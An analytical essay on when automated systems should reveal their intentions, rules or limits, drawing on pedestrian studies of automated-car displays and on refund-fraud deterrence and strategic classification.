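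People find it harder to tell what a car will do when there is no driver to look at. In the road-crossing experiment in *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian–Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021), participants understood the situation less well and hesitated more with an automated car than with an ordinary one. An external display on the automated car improved their understanding and reduced their hesitation, and explaining the display to them made the car's intention even easier to understand. According to the research summarised in *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025), displays are most useful when a car is moving slowly or its intention is unclear.

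### Displays that announce yielding

Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, tested what happens once people get used to such a display. Sixty people at the University of Leeds each faced 50 approaching cars on a virtual street projected around them. Each car came round a corner at 30 miles per hour and either stopped or drove on. When a car stopped, a white light band usually pulsed around it, which participants knew meant that it was giving way.

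People trusted the car more and entered the road earlier when the light was on. They entered even earlier when the light came on a second before the car began to brake rather than a second after.

On the 37th trial, after the light had correctly signalled 18 times that the car would stop, it came on but the car kept going. The car was then 38 metres away, less than three seconds from the participant. When it passed, 35% of participants were on the road, and some had walked far enough for it to hit them. The researchers had excluded seven people who often walked in front of cars that weren't stopping, so those who remained were the more careful ones. Trust fell sharply and then recovered almost immediately. When the light failed again on the last trial, nobody who was used to the early light was on the road. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suspect that these people had learned to wait until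 the car slowed.

*Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles* (Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz, 2019) reports the same quick recovery of trust. But only nine of the 18 participants saw a faulty display, and for some of those nine the error was harmless because the car stopped while showing a "wait" symbol.

Displays can mislead people even when they all work. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 people cross a virtual street as automated cars approached in two lanes. Some displays described what the car was doing ("Braking") and others told the pedestrian what to do ("Walk"). The ranges in the table cover the different kinds of display.

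| Cars with a display | Average wait before crossing |
|---|---|
| Neither lane | 11.7 seconds |
| First lane only | 7.6–8.9 seconds |
| Second lane only | 9.1–9.5 seconds |
| Both lanes | 13.4–15.0 seconds |

People were faster with one display than with none, but slower with two. Signals from a yielding car in the other lane caused most of the misjudgements, and "Walk" caused more of them than "Braking", although participants preferred "Walk". More than three-quarters of the participants worked or did research in transport, so the general public might do worse. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) suggests synchronising the signals of neighbouring cars.

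These experiments measured trust and mistakes, not exploitation. A pedestrian who steps out because the car's display lit up is relying on the car in good faith. The display gives an exploiter little extra help, since it lights up when the car is already giving way, and a pedestrian who starts crossing a second sooner can also let the car leave that much sooner.

A display could matter more through what people learn from it over time. If a light comes on whenever someone stands at the kerb, everyone watching learns the car's policy faster than they would from its braking alone. Displays can also discourage people from pushing in, if they show when the car is about to go as well as when it will yield. A car that clearly shows it is about to take its turn at a junction leaves less doubt for another driver to exploit than one that creeps forward too little to notice.

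### Labels that mark a car as driverless

A label identifying a car as driverless lets people apply what they know about driverless cars to the one in front of them, but it doesn't indicate what that car is about to do.

The case against labelling self-driving cars is that people may take advantage of cars they can identify. Volvo planned to leave its trial cars unmarked because it expected drivers to challenge them. In the Dutch field test by Soni and colleagues, drivers accepted smaller gaps in front of a car that looked self-driving. Tran and colleagues describe an experiment in which a conspicuously automated car made people with a low opinion of such cars more willing to cross in front of it. That result is consistent with exploitation, but these people may just have found the car easier to understand.

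Another risk is overtrust. Kaleefathullah and colleagues cite a study of a display that showed whether a car was driving itself. Some participants worried afterwards that people who knew this would trust the car too much and pay less attention to it.

The case for labels is that people misread a car if they are wrong about who is driving it. Tran and colleagues describe research in which a distracted person at the wheel of a fully automated car made pedestrians feel less safe, although that person wasn't driving. In another study they describe, pedestrians couldn't tell who was in charge of a partly automated car without a display, which suggested that such cars may need to show their driving status.

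Whether to label self-driving cars hardly matters for robotaxis, because their sensors already make them recognizable. It matters for private cars that people sometimes drive themselves. The evidence that a label makes other drivers aggressive is thin. Volvo's fear was a prediction, and drivers in the Dutch test only indicated when they would pull out, without actually doing so. Pedestrians, however, benefit from knowing whether the person they are trying to make eye contact with is controlling the car. On present evidence, that seems a good enough reason to label these cars, though a trial comparing labelled and unlabelled cars could easily change that conclusion.

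### A published limit and a random check

Suppose a shop publishes a promise to approve every refund claim under $25 and check every larger one. Honest customers know what to expect, but dishonest customers also know they can avoid a check by claiming $24.

The alternative is to check claims of every size at random. If a false claim gains *R* when it succeeds and costs the claimant *F* when the shop catches it, and the chance of being caught is *p*, the claimant gains (1 − *p*)*R* − *pF* on average. This is negative when

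*p* > *R*/(*R* + *F*).

With *R* at $25 and *F* at $225, the shop has to catch more than 10% of false claims. The formula has the same form as the pedestrian's threshold, *T*/(*T* + *C*), because both compare a likely small gain with an unlikely large loss.

The table compares the published limit with random checks whose rate follows the formula. It assumes that checks never miss a false claim and that *F* is always $225.

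| False claim | Chance of a check with the published limit | Claimant's average result | Random check rate at which cheating breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0% | gains $10 | 4.3% |
| $24 | 0% | gains $24 | 9.6% |
| $26 | 100% | loses $225 | 10.4% |
| $100 | 100% | loses $225 | 30.8% |

Because the limit is published, people know that they can falsely claim $24 without penalty, though a false claim of $26 would be disastrous. Someone who wants $72 can therefore split it into three claims of $24. If claims are instead checked at random, and larger ones more often, the risk rises gradually with the amount and no figure is especially attractive. Checking all claims at the same rate would be simpler but less effective, since at 10% a false claim of $100 would still gain $67.50 on average.

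Random checks work even if the shop publishes the rate and the penalty, because a cheat still can't know whether the shop will check a particular claim. Publishing them probably helps, because at a 10% rate, 59% of people who make five false claims get away with all five and might otherwise conclude that nobody checks.

The checks cost money too. If a shop has 1,000 honest small claims a month and checks 12% of them at $5 each, it spends $600 a month. The checks are worthwhile only if they deter at least 25 false claims of $24 each a month.

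The weak point is *F*. Many shops only refuse the false claims they catch, so the claimant loses nothing and *F* is zero. The formula then requires the shop to catch every false claim. Closing the customer's account raises *F* only if she values the account. A heavy penalty also falls on honest customers when reviewers wrongly reject their claims. If reviewers reject 5% of the honest claims they check, six of the 120 customers checked each month would face an undeserved $225 penalty.

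### Designing a rule for people who know it

Computer scientists study this problem as *strategic classification*. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models it as a game between a "jury" and a "contestant". The jury publishes a rule, *f*. The contestant starts with features *x* and can change them to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). He chooses the *y* that maximizes the benefit of the decision minus that cost. The jury wants its decision to match what the contestant deserved with his original features.

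Suppose a shop gives each customer a trust score and wants to approve refunds automatically for those who deserve 50 or more. Automatic approval is worth $25 to a customer, and faking each extra point costs $1, perhaps through small orders placed only to build up a history. If the shop publishes a pass mark of 50, anyone whose true score is above 25 can profitably fake the difference. The shop should publish 75 instead, because then only customers whose true score is above 50 will gain by reaching the pass mark.

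The higher mark restores the shop's accuracy, but a customer with a true score of 60 now has to spend $15 to get the treatment she already deserved. Hardt and colleagues show how to find a nearly optimal rule efficiently when the cost of gaming has a fairly simple form, as it does here. For costs in general, they prove the problem is computationally intractable.

In this game, gaming only makes people look better, but in the model in *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), it can also make them more valuable to the firm judging them. The firm looks both at features that make people more valuable and at features that merely tend to accompany value. If it publishes its algorithm, people acquire the accompanying features, which then stop distinguishing anyone. The firm has to rely more on the features that add value, so people have more reason to improve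 them. Publishing the algorithm can therefore leave the firm better off, but it doesn't always help the people being judged, who may have to pay for the improvement.

Whether a shop gains in this way depends on what its rule rewards. Keeping a false claim to $24 doesn't make a customer more honest. But if a shop promises an instant refund once staff have opened the returned parcel and found the right goods, customers can qualify only by sending the goods back. Similarly, a self-driving car could wait for people standing at a marked crossing but not for people standing elsewhere, which would give pedestrians a reason to walk to the crossing. The car would still have to brake for anyone who stepped into the road.

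### The case against secrecy

A company might prefer to hide its rule instead of designing one that still works when people know it. Secrecy unfairly favors people who make frequent claims, because they find out what works anyway. It also makes appeals difficult, because a customer can't show that the software misapplied a rule she has never seen, or argue that the rule itself is unreasonable.

Simple rules are also hard to keep secret. Suppose a shop hides its limit for automatic approval, but claims below it go through instantly and larger ones take a day. If the limit is between $0 and $100, each test claim can halve the range, so seven claims would find it to within a dollar. A group of cheats could split those seven claims among themselves and pass the answer to thousands of others. Staff can also reveal the limit, as a worker on a Chinese platform did. Anyone can try to work out a robotaxi's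 rules by watching it on the road.

Secrecy works better for details that a company can change quickly, such as which traces of editing its software looks for in a photo, because cheats have to rediscover them after each change. Honest customers don't need to know these details, so they lose little as long as they can ask a person to review a refusal.

### Intention, rule and limits

A system could disclose what it is about to do, the general rule it follows, or its limits. Much of the argument about transparency becomes easier once it is clear which of these is meant.

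Revealing a *present intention* mostly helps people acting in good faith. A pedestrian learns that a car is stopping now, and a shop's customer learns that a person is reviewing her claim and will answer tomorrow. An exploiter gains a second or two on the road and almost nothing from the shop's update. The main danger is that people will trust the signal too much, so a car's display should supplement the cues from its movement rather than replace them.

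A *general rule* is more useful to both sides. Honest people can plan around it and hold the company to it, while exploiters learn which cue to produce. Who gains most depends on how easily people can fake the cue. A company can safely publish "we refund damaged goods", but publishing "we don't check claims under $25" invites false claims. The company might as well publish a rule it can't hide, such as that its cars yield to people in their path, because secrecy would keep the rule only from people who rarely meet the cars.

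The case for telling people about a system's *limits* is stronger on roads than in shops. Pedestrians should know that a car can't stop instantly and may fail to see them, because knowing this makes them safer and less tempted to step out. Kaleefathullah and colleagues recommend teaching people that a light signalling that a car is yielding may be meant for someone else. But a list of the fake photos that a refund checker misses would help almost nobody except cheats, so a company could give it to an auditor instead of publishing it.

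The fact that a cone on the hood immobilises a robotaxi is harder to classify, because it helps protesters and harassers but also fire crews who need to keep a car away from their hoses. A company could give emergency services their own way to stop its cars, then remove the weakness that everyone else can use.

### From random checks to random braking

Random choices can protect a refund system, but in a car they can injure people. The best strategy in Sequential Chicken includes random choices that sometimes end in a crash, which can harm a person far more than a refund check does.

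An honest customer whose claim is checked waits a day or sends another photo. If the reviewer wrongly rejects the claim, the customer can appeal and the shop can pay her back. The shop also finds out whether a claim was false before it punishes anyone. A car that sometimes didn't brake would hit whoever was in front of it, whether that was someone exploiting it or a child chasing a ball, and no appeal could undo the injury. Randomly not braking is therefore unacceptable, even at rates far lower than a shop would use for checks.

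Where the law doesn't require a car to give way, the car could decide at random, while still far off, whether to let a waiting pedestrian cross. It would then make the decision obvious by braking early, or by keeping its speed and displaying a signal that it wasn't yielding. Pedestrians couldn't predict the decision but could easily read it once the car had made it. If someone stepped out anyway, the car would stop.

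Yielding at random to people waiting to cross would make them less sure that a vehicle will let them go first, but it wouldn't deter anyone who had learned that the vehicle always stops when they step out.

A closer equivalent of the refund check would randomise enforcement instead of braking. The car would always stop, its cameras would record the encounter, and officials would review a random share of recordings for clear offences. Jumping the queue at a stop sign saves a driver only a few seconds, so even a small chance of a fine would deter it. Officials could identify drivers by their number plates, but identifying pedestrians would require something like face recognition on every street where robotaxis run. That much surveillance would be out of proportion to the few seconds it saved the cars.
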